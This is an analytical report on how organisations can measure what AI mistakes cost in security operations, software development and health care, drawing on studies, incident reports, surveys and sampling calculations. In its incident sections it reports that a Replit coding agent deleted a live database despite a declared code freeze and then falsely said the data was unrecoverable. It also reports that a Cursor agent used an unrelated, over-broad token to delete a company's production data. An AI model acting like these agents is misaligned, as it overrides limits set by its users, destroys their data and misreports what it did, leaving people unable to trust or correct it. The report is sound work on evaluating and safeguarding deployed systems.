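Security teams have an even harder time finding out what they missed, because intruders try to stay hidden. They know much more about false alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Survey participants gave widely different figures. One said that about 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

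The interviews showed that "false positive" covers two kinds of alert. Analysts used "false alarm" for an alert with no security event behind it. One furniture seller, for instance, set off an alarm whenever it sold a drop table, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. A "benign trigger" is a correct alert about something the organisation accepts. For example, a tool may report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java when the company already knows this and needs that version for an old program. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the supposed false positives to benign triggers.

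A laboratory test would count the Java alert as correct, but the security team would record it as a false positive. Making the tool better at recognising Java would not prevent these false positives, because the tool lacks information about the company. A benign trigger may also involve a real weakness, so an analyst used to dismissing Java alerts could dismiss one that comes from an attack.

The survey also suggests that teams know little about their misses. Fourteen of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. When asked whether the tools often miss real events, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Twenty people are too few to represent the profession, but one would expect this split if people see every false alarm and only a few misses.

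Commercial incentives affect the records too. Some analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they passed on every suspicious alert to avoid looking incompetent or incurring fines. The number of alerts they pass on therefore depends partly on the contract. If a customer finds that one provider raises more false alarms than another, the difference might come from their contracts.

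### Faster resolution in live operations

Microsoft has published some of the few studies of AI in live security operations, using records from its own products. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) measured how long analysts took to resolve incidents, which are groups of related alerts. Using data on 95,522 incidents, they compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts, with 88 similar ones that had not.

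The study used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in resolution time among adopters and subtracts the change among non-adopters over the same period. This removes any trend that affects both groups equally. By the third month, adopters' resolution times were 30.13% shorter than the trend among non-adopters would predict. The first and second months showed no significant difference. The third-month result only just reached statistical significance, and its standard error implies that the true reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50%.

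The study does not show that Copilot caused the difference. An organisation whose security budget grows might buy Copilot and hire more analysts at the same time. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the organisations most likely to benefit are also the most likely to buy. They also counted as adopters only organisations that had used Copilot at least 200 times. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what an average organisation would gain.

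The figure also does not measure mistakes, because the clock stops when an analyst marks an incident as resolved, whether or not the analyst was right. A team that immediately closed three in ten incidents without reading them would also cut its average resolution time by about 30%. The main analysis excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours, because shift changes and other priorities can prolong them. But a complicated intrusion may well take longer than that, so the figure mostly describes routine work. Extending the limit to two days gave a similar estimate, which somewhat reduces this concern.

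### A detection agent graded by its customers

A later Microsoft study, *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026), does measure errors, though mainly false alarms. It describes an agent that re-examines security incidents for malicious activity that the original alerts missed. The agent runs in tens of thousands of organisations and raises a new alert in about 15% of the incidents it investigates. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 871 correct, a precision of 80.1%.

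The grades came from 208 organisations, at most about 1% of the agent's users, and each customer chose which alerts to grade. Analysts may be more likely to grade an alert that was obviously wrong or one that revealed a serious attack. The published margin of error, from 77.6% to 82.3%, does not account for this possible bias.

Customers can also grade alerts wrongly. If they grade both correct and wrong alerts with 85% accuracy, a measured precision of 80.1% implies a true precision of about 93%. But if they accept every correct alert and a third of the wrong ones, the true precision is only 70%. The second possibility is plausible because analysts in the phishing trial described earlier often accepted an agent's wrong verdict. Nobody can tell which estimate is closer to the truth without checking the grades.

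Customers also do not grade the other 85% of investigations, in which the agent raised no new alert. To estimate how much the agent misses, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents that experts already understood, removed the alerts for one phase of each attack, and tested whether the agent could recover the missing activity. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it recovered about two thirds. Its precision was 97%, compared with 80.1% in the customers' grades, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The customers graded alerts from an older model, GPT-4.1, and the test used only known attacks, which gave the agent fewer chances to mistake harmless activity for an attack.

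Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the agent misses attacks in general, and the test covers only attacks that somebody had already found. The agent also starts from existing incidents, so it never investigates an intrusion that set off no alert. Freitas and Gharib report that 51% of incidents in Microsoft's data are never resolved, so even a correct new alert may go unresolved.

The agent could still be good value. The median investigation costs $2.04 in model fees. At that price, with alerts in 15% of investigations and a precision of 80%, each correct alert would cost about $17, before computing costs and analysts' time. That is very little compared with the cost of a serious breach. But to decide whether they can do without other safeguards, customers need to know how many attacks remain undetected, which these records don't include.

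### AI companions in two security teams

Two studies from a February 2026 workshop at NDSS, a security research conference, examine daily work more closely. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. Two researchers working as junior analysts at a university each handled some of eight real tickets, once with the assistant and once without it. The paper reports that the assistant cut the time per ticket by about 40%.

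The order of the two attempts had a large effect because the second was always easier once the researchers knew the case. Using the assistant took 56% less total time than manual work on tickets they handled by hand first, but only 4% less on tickets where they used the assistant first. Alternating the order helps to cancel out this effect, and the total saving across all eight tickets was 36%, but eight tickets give only a rough estimate. The researchers had also built the assistant, which they acknowledge could bias the result.

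On one ticket, the assistant wrongly concluded that an attacker was trying to manipulate a database, and it recommended isolating the server and blocking the sender. The alert had come from a request for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", which resembles a database command. The assistant corrected its verdict after the researcher told it to look at the network traffic. Catching the error depended on a reviewer who doubted the report. The study compares working times and does not report how often the assistant's verdicts were right.

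For *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues placed two researchers in a company's security team for six months. The researchers and the team's analysts built tools for writing database queries, finding unmonitored computers and working out how an incident began. Analysts said the tools saved time. A month after leaving, the researchers contacted three of them, and two were still using the tools.

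Continued use is evidence that the tools were useful, but it does not show how often they were wrong. The researchers had trouble checking the third tool because the company rarely wrote formal reports on the causes of incidents, except severe ones. With few past investigations to compare against, they had to rely largely on whether analysts found the output convincing, and a plausible but wrong explanation could pass that check.

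### Code after it is merged

Software projects keep unusually complete records. They store every proposed change, the reviewers' comments, the decision to merge it and any later change to the same lines. Developers can revert a change that causes trouble, which restores the previous code. These records make it easy to calculate how often projects merge AI-written code and how often they revert it, but those rates may be misleading measures of the code's quality.

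A merge shows only that a reviewer accepted the change. All 30 changes tested in *Merged, Not Measured* would count as successes in the projects' own records, including the nine that did not make the software significantly faster. A rejection is just as hard to interpret. A maintainer may close a good change because somebody else has already fixed the problem.

Revert counts miss even more mistakes. Suppose agents write 1,000 merged changes and 50 contain a defect. Twenty cause visible failures, and developers revert ten of these changes and fix the other ten with new code. The remaining 30 defects, which might include slow code or security holes, go unnoticed. The revert rate is 1% but the defect rate is 5%, and the unnoticed defects may be the most expensive.

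Comparing defect counts in AI-written and human code can be misleading when the human code is older, because developers have had more time to find its defects. Suppose both have the same number of defects and developers discover half of the remaining ones each year. They will have found about 16% of the defects in AI-written code after three months, but 88% of those in human code after three years. The human code would appear to have more than five times as many defects. A fair comparison has to follow both for the same length of time, and by the time developers have found enough defects to compare, they may have moved on to a newer model.

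It is also often unclear who wrote the code. An agent that submits a change under its own name is easy to identify, but a developer can paste in AI-written code and submit it as their own. If the supposedly human group contains a lot of AI-written code, the difference between the two groups will look smaller than it is. Developers may also check AI code carefully before submitting it under their own names, which would make the labelled AI code look worse than AI code in general.

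Review times avoid some of these problems because a project can measure them immediately. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, which is evidence that checking took more work. This does not show whether reviewers caught a larger or smaller share of mistakes, since a review could take longer because the reviewer was more careful, the code was harder to understand, or the change waited longer in a queue.

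### How much the records undercount

A simple formula shows how far unrecorded misses can distort a system's apparent performance. Let TP be the number of real cases it finds, FN the number it misses, and d the share of misses that somebody later discovers. Then:

**apparent sensitivity = TP / (TP + d × FN)**

Suppose a system finds 60 of 100 real cases. If staff later discover one in ten of the misses, the records show 60 cases found and 4 missed, which gives a sensitivity of 94% when the true figure is 60%. If staff then search more thoroughly and discover half of the misses, the apparent sensitivity drops to 75%. The records have become more accurate, but a manager could conclude from the drop that the software had got worse.

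Undercounting also makes good and bad systems look alike. A second system that finds 80 of the 100 cases misses half as many as the first. But if one miss in ten is discovered, its apparent sensitivity is 98%, only four points above the first system's 94%.

The security team at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications kept unusually long records. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million of its alerts from 2018 to 2022, nearly 80,000 a day. Yang (2024) counts 227 reports of true attacks there over the two decades to 2022, or about 11 a year. These reports are valuable for testing which alerts accompany real attacks, but they can include only the attacks that somebody found, and nobody could have checked every alert by hand.

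Teams record some misses as false positives. Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, and analysts recognise six and close the other four as false positives. The records show a precision of 6% and no missed attacks. The tool's actual precision was 10%, and the analysts missed four attacks that it had found. Security teams regularly adjust their tools to suppress alerts that seem to be noise, so these records might lead them to switch off the rule that detected the four attacks.

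AI systems can learn mistakes from the people whose decisions they are trained on. Banstola and colleagues cite AACT, a triage system that learned from analysts' past decisions which alerts to suppress, and reduced one security team's workload by more than 60%. If analysts had wrongly closed alerts about real attacks, a system trained this way could learn to close similar ones. A test that used the same analysts' decisions as its answer key would then count those closures as correct, which would lower the system's laboratory error rate.

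## Incident reports and surveys

Incident reports often explain how a serious failure happened, because someone thought it was bad enough to reconstruct. The routine records of a hospital or a software team seldom include that explanation. Surveys and online discussions cover a less visible effect of mistakes, the time people spend checking outputs that usually turn out to be right. Neither source gives an error rate, but both show some of the effects of mistakes in deployed workflows.

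### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. According to SaaStr's account, after nine days the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

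Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but Replit's system did not enforce the freeze. Replit also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent with permission to change test data could therefore delete live data, and nobody had to approve the deletion.

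The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback function that covered database changes. The agent's false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because the data would have stayed lost if Lemkin had believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, as NDTV reports, promised a refund. The company began separating development databases from live ones and giving its agent access to backup documentation. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, though SaaStr doubted the mode would enforce a freeze.

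### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Crane, the founder, describes the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

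The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed every other operation on the account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held live data, and its backups disappeared too.

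A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that commands sent by software had no such delay. The system treated the agent's command like one from any other program, so the hazard was not specific to AI. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same command. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

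Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway let users limit what a token could do. Crane writes that it did not. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. Each has a reason to blame the other, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. They agree that the token had full access and that the command took effect at once.

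The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups, and it recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. Most of the disruption therefore came from the nearly two days before anyone established that the data could be recovered.

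Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made by software. If that delay had been in place in April, PocketOS might have lost a few minutes to the same mistake by the same model.

Both agents were given written instructions that should have stopped them. Cursor's included a rule against destructive commands in git, the software that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The two cases support Crane's argument that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

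The agents' explanations are weaker evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model generates such explanations afterwards, when asked, and they may be as inaccurate as the Replit agent's claim that the data was gone. The command, the token's permissions and the missing delay are better established because Crane and Railway both describe them.

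### A mistake that the reviewer noticed

In a smaller incident in London, an error took effect even after somebody had spotted it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he did not have the disease.

A patient's doctors' practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that drafts summaries of incoming medical documents. He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary left that out and instead recorded chest pain, probable heart disease, type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

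Annie could only suggest a summary, and a person had to review it before filing. According to a representative of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the reviewer noticed the mistake and began correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Apparently nobody compared the saved record with the hospital's document. The day after the patient opened the letter, a nurse taking his blood questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them found the false entry. The known harm was brief worry and some wasted time, but the same record could have misled a doctor treating him in an emergency.

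Many experiments on human checking would count this reviewer as having caught the error. To measure a catch rate that reflects cost, a practice would have to check what its staff save as well as what they notice. The NHS representative called the incident a one-off human error, while another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces inaccurate summaries. The worker's explanation is more useful for estimating cost, because staff have more chances to save the wrong version when more summaries need correcting.

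Patients have also caught mistakes by AI scribes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports on a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Patients are more likely to notice a drug they have never taken than a missing warning or a slightly wrong dose, so the errors they report are not a representative sample.

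### What gets into an incident database

The AI Incident Database, one of several collections of such reports, had gathered 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Several reports can describe the same incident, so this is not a count of incidents. US law requires airlines to report accidents, but AI companies have had no comparable general duty, so the database relies on cases that reached the popular or research press. Its documentation describes the collection as representative of "public incidents" and not of all incidents.

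*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. Dramatic harm to an identifiable, English-speaking victim is more likely to pass these filters than a quiet mistake inside a company.

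The filters' effects multiply. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a quiet one has a 50% chance. Of 100 dramatic failures, about 53 would enter the database (100 × 0.9⁶). Of 1,000 quiet failures, about 16 would (1,000 × 0.5⁶). Dramatic failures would then make up 9% of all failures but 77% of the entries. A company that set its safety budget by the database's proportions would spend too little on quiet failures, unless dramatic ones also did far more damage.

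Some harms never produce an event to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, which excludes gradual damage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example of harm that incident collections undercount. Code that becomes a little harder to maintain with each AI-written change would be missing for the same reason. Employees may also hide their use of AI when their employer forbids it.

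The entries can also misstate the loss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to describe incidents from news reports. Its entry on Lemkin's database, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss, although he recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, listed under *Railway API*, mentions the recovery. Early reports of both deletions overstated the loss, so anyone who uses such entries to estimate costs should look for later accounts.

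Incident collections are still useful for learning how systems fail. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can find and use a token intended for something else, and a company can check its own files for such tokens without knowing how often this happens. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which makes causes hard to identify. The PocketOS case is unusually clear because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts, including the command itself.

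### Failures without a number of uses

Researchers can't calculate an incident rate from a count of incidents unless they know how many times people used the system. The reports on TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, illustrate the problem. Its maker added AI to the software in 2021. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the US Food and Drug Administration had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the change and at least 100 after it. At least ten of the later reports involved injured patients, two of whom allegedly had strokes.

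If the later reports cover about four years, they arrived more than nine times as often as before. But Reuters does not say how many operations used the device. If surgeons also used it nine times as often, the risk per operation may not have changed. If they used it no more than before, either the device became much more dangerous or people became more likely to report problems. The agency sometimes receives several reports of one event, and the reports do not establish the cause. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

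Even a report that attributes an error to the AI may be wrong. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal event. If the company's own judgement is right, counting reports would overstate the number of misses sixteenfold.

It is also unclear which denominator to use for incident rates, and an article on Tech Policy Press points out that different choices give different rates for the same harms in health care. Suppose a tool contributes to five injuries in a year. It runs during 1,000,000 patient visits, gives advice in 100,000 of them, and clinicians follow the advice in 20,000. The rate is 5, 50 or 250 injuries per million, depending on which number the hospital divides by. None of these rates shows whether patients would have done better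 without the tool, because that requires a comparison with unassisted care.

Incident counts are also a poor way to compare how often different companies' products fail. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links 1,901 incidents to the companies involved and compares them with the risks that listed companies disclosed to US regulators. OpenAI, which was not part of the main sample, had more incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet, Google's parent. Its products have many users and attract a lot of press attention, so its incident count is weak evidence of how often they fail. It is also unclear from the study whether an incident outside the disclosed risks cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company did not disclose.

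### What security practitioners say

Most AI mistakes never become incidents, because somebody corrects them and carries on. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on that routine work in 892 posts from Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, they sorted the opinions in those posts by topic.

| Topic | Positive posts | Negative posts |
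|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

The reliability figures do not show that the tools usually fail, or even that most users think they do, because people whose tool works are likely to write about the time it saves and mention reliability only when it fails. The praise also needs careful interpretation, because practitioners who credited AI with reducing false alarms, in 18 posts, could not easily tell whether it had also hidden attacks.

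Only ten posts discussed the extra work of checking and correcting AI output. One practitioner wrote that the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Another had used AI to write firewall rules and, after checking them, was not sure it had saved any time. By contrast, a senior analyst reported that in a team that did not let the AI take any action itself, the average time to triage an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two. Experiences varied widely, and ten posts are too few to estimate how much work checking usually takes.

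Practitioners gave the tools little freedom. Only five posts described AI handling whole classes of routine work with minimal human involvement. In one, a self-described head of security had a system that could disconnect computers from the network and disable accounts. Of the posts about tools in active use, 28% concerned scripts and database queries and 26% reports, compared with 18% for alert triage and incident response. Nath and colleagues suggest that analysts favour tasks they control and can check easily.

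If this caution leads analysts to use AI mainly where mistakes do little harm, their losses will be small even if the AI is unreliable. A manager who relied on those small losses to let the same model close alerts unsupervised would be moving it to work where its mistakes do far more harm.

Nath and colleagues could not verify the anonymous posters' jobs, and they note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than practitioners in general. Opinions may have changed since September 2025 as models improved. Among posts that discussed adoption, the share describing active use was 27% in the year to September 2024 and 58% over the following 11 months, although the first figure comes from only 26 posts. The share from people who were not using the tools hardly changed.

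### Knowing when to stop checking

*AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) discusses a November essay by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on the "verification burden", the effort of checking work that an AI system did but a person must answer for. Feigh explains that checking can be so tiring because it has no obvious stopping point. Somebody who writes a report generally knows when it is good enough, but somebody who checks an AI-written one does not know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

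In principle, a reviewer should keep checking as long as the expected savings from another minute exceed its cost. If a minute costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $500, another minute is worthwhile when it has more than a one in 500 chance of finding an error.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 5% | 1% |
| Worthwhile checking time | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Outputs with an uncaught error | 0.31% | 0.25% |
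| Cost of checking and uncaught errors, per output | $5.56 | $3.25 |

The newer model makes a fifth as many errors, but the cost falls by only about 40%. Almost as many errors get through as before, because a sensible reviewer responds to the improvement mostly by spending less time checking. As Feigh points out, real reviewers do not know these probabilities, so they may stop too early or keep checking much longer than is useful.

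Wilkins goes further and concludes that AI is more trouble than it is worth. The article has no time measurements to support such a general claim, and the field trials do not support it either. In Microsoft's phishing trial, for instance, analysts with AI found attacks much faster than analysts without it.

### Rare losses and daily checking

Incident reports and surveys cover different parts of a company's costs. Suppose 50 developers each spend half an hour a day checking AI output, at $60 an hour. Over 220 working days, the checking costs $330,000. Suppose also that permanently losing a production database would cost the company $2 million. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year, the expected cost is $20,000, much less than the cost of checking. At 20%, it is $400,000, which is more.

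Incident reports can help the company imagine the $2 million loss, and it could estimate the half hour by surveying its own developers, but neither source gives the annual chance of disaster. A benchmark score provides none of the three. The score would be the same whether the agent's token could delete the live database or only a test copy, and whether developers checked the agent's work for ten minutes a day or two hours.

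The $330,000 also may not protect the company against the $2 million loss. Reading the agents' code afterwards would not have saved Lemkin's or Crane's database, because both agents deleted the data before anyone could intervene. Separate databases, a narrower token or a delay before deletion would have limited the damage and added almost nothing to the daily cost of checking. At the London practice, somebody already reviewed every summary, so the practice needed fewer wrong summaries, or software that made it harder to save the uncorrected version by mistake.

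## What measurement in deployment would require

An organisation that wants to know what its AI system's mistakes cost has to estimate the terms of the cost formula in its own workflow. Published evaluations rarely provide them. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) cites a count in which 83% of evaluations focused on technical correctness and only 5% on behaviour over time. Most methods for measuring the missing terms are simple, but some need tens of thousands of cases.

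### A method for each term

In shadow mode, the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. Reviewers later compare the outputs with what staff decided and what happened next, to measure how often each type of error occurs in the real mix of cases. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a test of AI advice in respiratory medicine, recommends starting with silent or simulated workflows, testing the exact model version and settings that the hospital will use, and repeating the validation after every model update.

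Reviewers need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. They can rarely examine that many in depth, so they start with cases where the system and the staff disagreed, though the staff will be wrong in some of these. They also need a random sample of agreements, because both may have made the same mistake. Shadow mode, in which the system runs alongside staff without affecting the work, suits systems that advise better than agents that act, because once an agent's plan departs from what the staff did, the records no longer show what would have happened next.

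Audits of closed cases measure how many real cases the whole workflow missed. Auditors take a random sample of closed cases and investigate each one afresh, without seeing the original verdict. If they find no missed attack in n closed alerts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below q when:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q**

To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 closed alerts was a missed attack, a security team has to audit about 30,000 closed alerts and find no missed attacks. At 20 minutes and $20 per alert, that costs $600,000. If the sample contains one missed attack, the team has to audit about 47,000 alerts in total. Even a system with one missed attack per 20,000 closed alerts would pass the 30,000-alert audit less than a quarter of the time. If the auditors recognise only 80% of the missed attacks they review, the initial sample has to be 37,500 alerts instead of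 30,000.

Sampling riskier cases more heavily can reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose a tenth of the closed alerts involve critical servers or other warning signs, and past attacks suggest that this tenth contains at least 90% of the misses. An overall miss rate of 1 in 10,000 then means a rate of at least 9 in 10,000 in the riskier tenth, which auditors can rule out with about 3,300 audits there. If the tenth contains only half of the misses, they need 6,000. The saving depends on having evidence for that share, because without it the missed attacks could all be among the alerts that nobody audited.

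Seeded errors, which are known mistakes that the organisation plants in the workflow, measure the catch rate. To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the number of seeded errors should be about:

**n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²**

Estimating the catch rate, c, requires the most seeded errors when c is 50%. In that case, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 errors, and a margin of 5 requires about 385. These numbers apply to estimating the catch rate of the reviewers who took part. A vendor who wants to predict the catch rate at other companies needs more reviewers as well as more errors, because catch rates vary from person to person. The seeded errors should also resemble the system's own, so mistakes from the shadow period are a good source.

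The loss from an uncaught error is harder to measure. An organisation can link each error it discovers late to what followed, such as a readmission or an outage, and compare the result with similar cases that had no error. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the effort of long-term tracking as an obstacle. It also cites research that found correct answers for live cases are often late, costly or unavailable. For losses too rare to observe, the organisation has to rely on other organisations' incidents and test whether its decision changes across a plausible range of losses.

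The time spent checking is easier to measure, since software can record when a reviewer opens and finishes each output. *KnowBench* (2026), from a vendor of clinical AI, measures edits instead. It compares AI drafts with the notes clinicians signed in more than a million patient encounters, and reports a 97.99% reduction in effort. But counting edits treats a clinician who reads a note for three minutes and changes nothing the same as one who signs it unread. The vendor also trains its system on this measurement, which could reward mistakes that clinicians overlook.

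An organisation can measure the net effect by giving the system to teams in a random order, much as the Kenyan trials randomly assigned clinicians. *CardioBench* (2026), a test of AI in heart care, recommends that such studies measure the clinician and model together, including time saved, errors intercepted and patient outcomes. Comparing teams with and without the system does not show which part of the workflow to fix.

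### A design for alert triage

Suppose a company receives 30,000 security alerts a month, and analysts triage all of them by hand. The company wants an AI agent to close the harmless ones. An analyst would spend about a minute checking each proposed closure and could reopen the alert. The company wants to know whether this check is worth the analysts' time. These figures are invented.

Before collecting data, the company defines what counts as a missed attack and divides the alerts into two groups. The riskier group contains alerts about administrator accounts and critical servers. It also contains alerts for which the agent's searches return nothing, since Tsegai and colleagues found many misses among these. The ordinary group contains all other alerts.

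In month 1, the agent runs in shadow mode and would have closed 27,000 alerts, of which 3,000 are riskier and 24,000 ordinary. Analysts escalated 300 of these, all riskier, and their investigations find six attacks. Senior analysts then audit some of the alerts that both the analysts and the agent judged harmless, taking 900 of the 2,700 riskier ones and 600 of the 24,000 ordinary ones. They find one attack, in the riskier group. Since they audited a third of that group, the company counts this attack as three, adds the six already found, and estimates that the agent would miss nine attacks a month. The true number among the riskier alerts could be from 7 to about 20. The audits take 500 hours and cost $30,000.

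In month 2, the agent goes live in 20 of the company's 40 offices, chosen at random. The company compares the time per alert in the two groups of offices and stages the same simulated attacks in both, because real attacks are too rare to compare. If the standard deviation of the time per alert is about equal to its average, detecting a 10% change would take roughly 1,600 alerts per group, or more if the offices differ. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of simulated attacks found would take about 80 attacks per group.

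In months 3 to 6, the agent serves every office, and the company plants 24 wrong closures a month, 96 in all. Each is a recorded or simulated attack that the agent appears to have judged harmless. Analysts reopen 58 of them, a catch rate of 60%, with a confidence interval from about 50% to 70%. The average check takes one minute and costs $1. From past incidents, managers estimate that one missed attack in 20 leads to a breach costing $400,000, an average of $20,000 per missed attack.

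| Policy | Checking per month | Uncaught attacks per month | Total cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 9 | $180,000 |
| Check every closure | $27,000 | 3.6 | $99,000 |
| Check only riskier closures | $3,000 | 3.6 | $75,000 |

The loss estimate is the least reliable number, but it hardly affects the decision about riskier closures, because checking them is worthwhile unless a missed attack costs less than about $560.

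The decision about ordinary closures is much less certain, because the last row assumes that they contain no missed attacks. Finding none in 600 audits is compatible with a rate of 1 in 200, or 120 missed attacks a month. Checking ordinary closures pays for itself if they contain at least two missed attacks a month, a rate of 1 in 12,000. To rule out that rate, auditors would need to check 36,000 closures and find no missed attacks, which would take five years at 600 a month.

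The one-minute checks provide this evidence much faster. If analysts catch 60% of missed attacks, checking 24,000 closures is as informative as auditing 14,400 in full. If the checks find no attacks among ordinary closures for two and a half months, the company could stop checking them. This assumes that analysts catch real misses as often as seeded ones, which may be too optimistic, since an attack that fooled the agent may also fool an analyst. The company should therefore continue some full audits alongside the checks, and keep doing them after the checks end because attackers change their methods.

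### Clinical advice and code

A hospital can use the same sequence for clinical advice, but finding the right answer takes more work because a panel of physicians has to judge a sample of cases, and its members will sometimes disagree. The panel should look especially for omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study. The hospital also has to measure each use separately. According to *RESPClinBench*, a system that drafts follow-up instructions needs different validation from one that interprets scans or recommends inhaler changes.

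Where errors are common, a hospital can measure the catch rate using errors the system actually made instead of planting them. Reviewers find the errors in a random sample of AI-drafted notes, then check whether each one is still in the version the clinician signed. In the census by Fox and colleagues, 31% of notes contained an error, so about 300 notes would provide roughly 96 errors.

Software companies can experiment more freely. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) contrasts health care with coding, where developers can test a system in a sandbox, an isolated copy that cannot affect real users. A team can run an agent on problems that its developers are already solving and compare the results. It can also plant a defect in a proposed change and have software block the release if the reviewer approves the change. To find missed defects, the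 team can re-review a random sample of merged changes after 90 days, giving human- and AI-written code the same time for defects to appear.

Releasing a change to 1% of users first both measures and limits the damage, provided the team can reverse that damage. This works well for a slow web page, but a leak of confidential data is permanent even if it affects only 1% of accounts.

### Patients, staff and vendors

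Planting a wrong drug dose in a real patient's record would be indefensible if the dose could reach the patient. A hospital can instead add fictional patients to the clinician's queue, or have the software reveal the planted error as soon as the clinician accepts it, before any order goes out. Removing the error must not depend on the clinician, because in the London incident the reviewer noticed the false diagnoses and still saved them. Even harmless planted errors take time from real patients, about five hours for 96 errors at three minutes each. They may also make clinicians reject more correct advice, so the hospital should measure that too.

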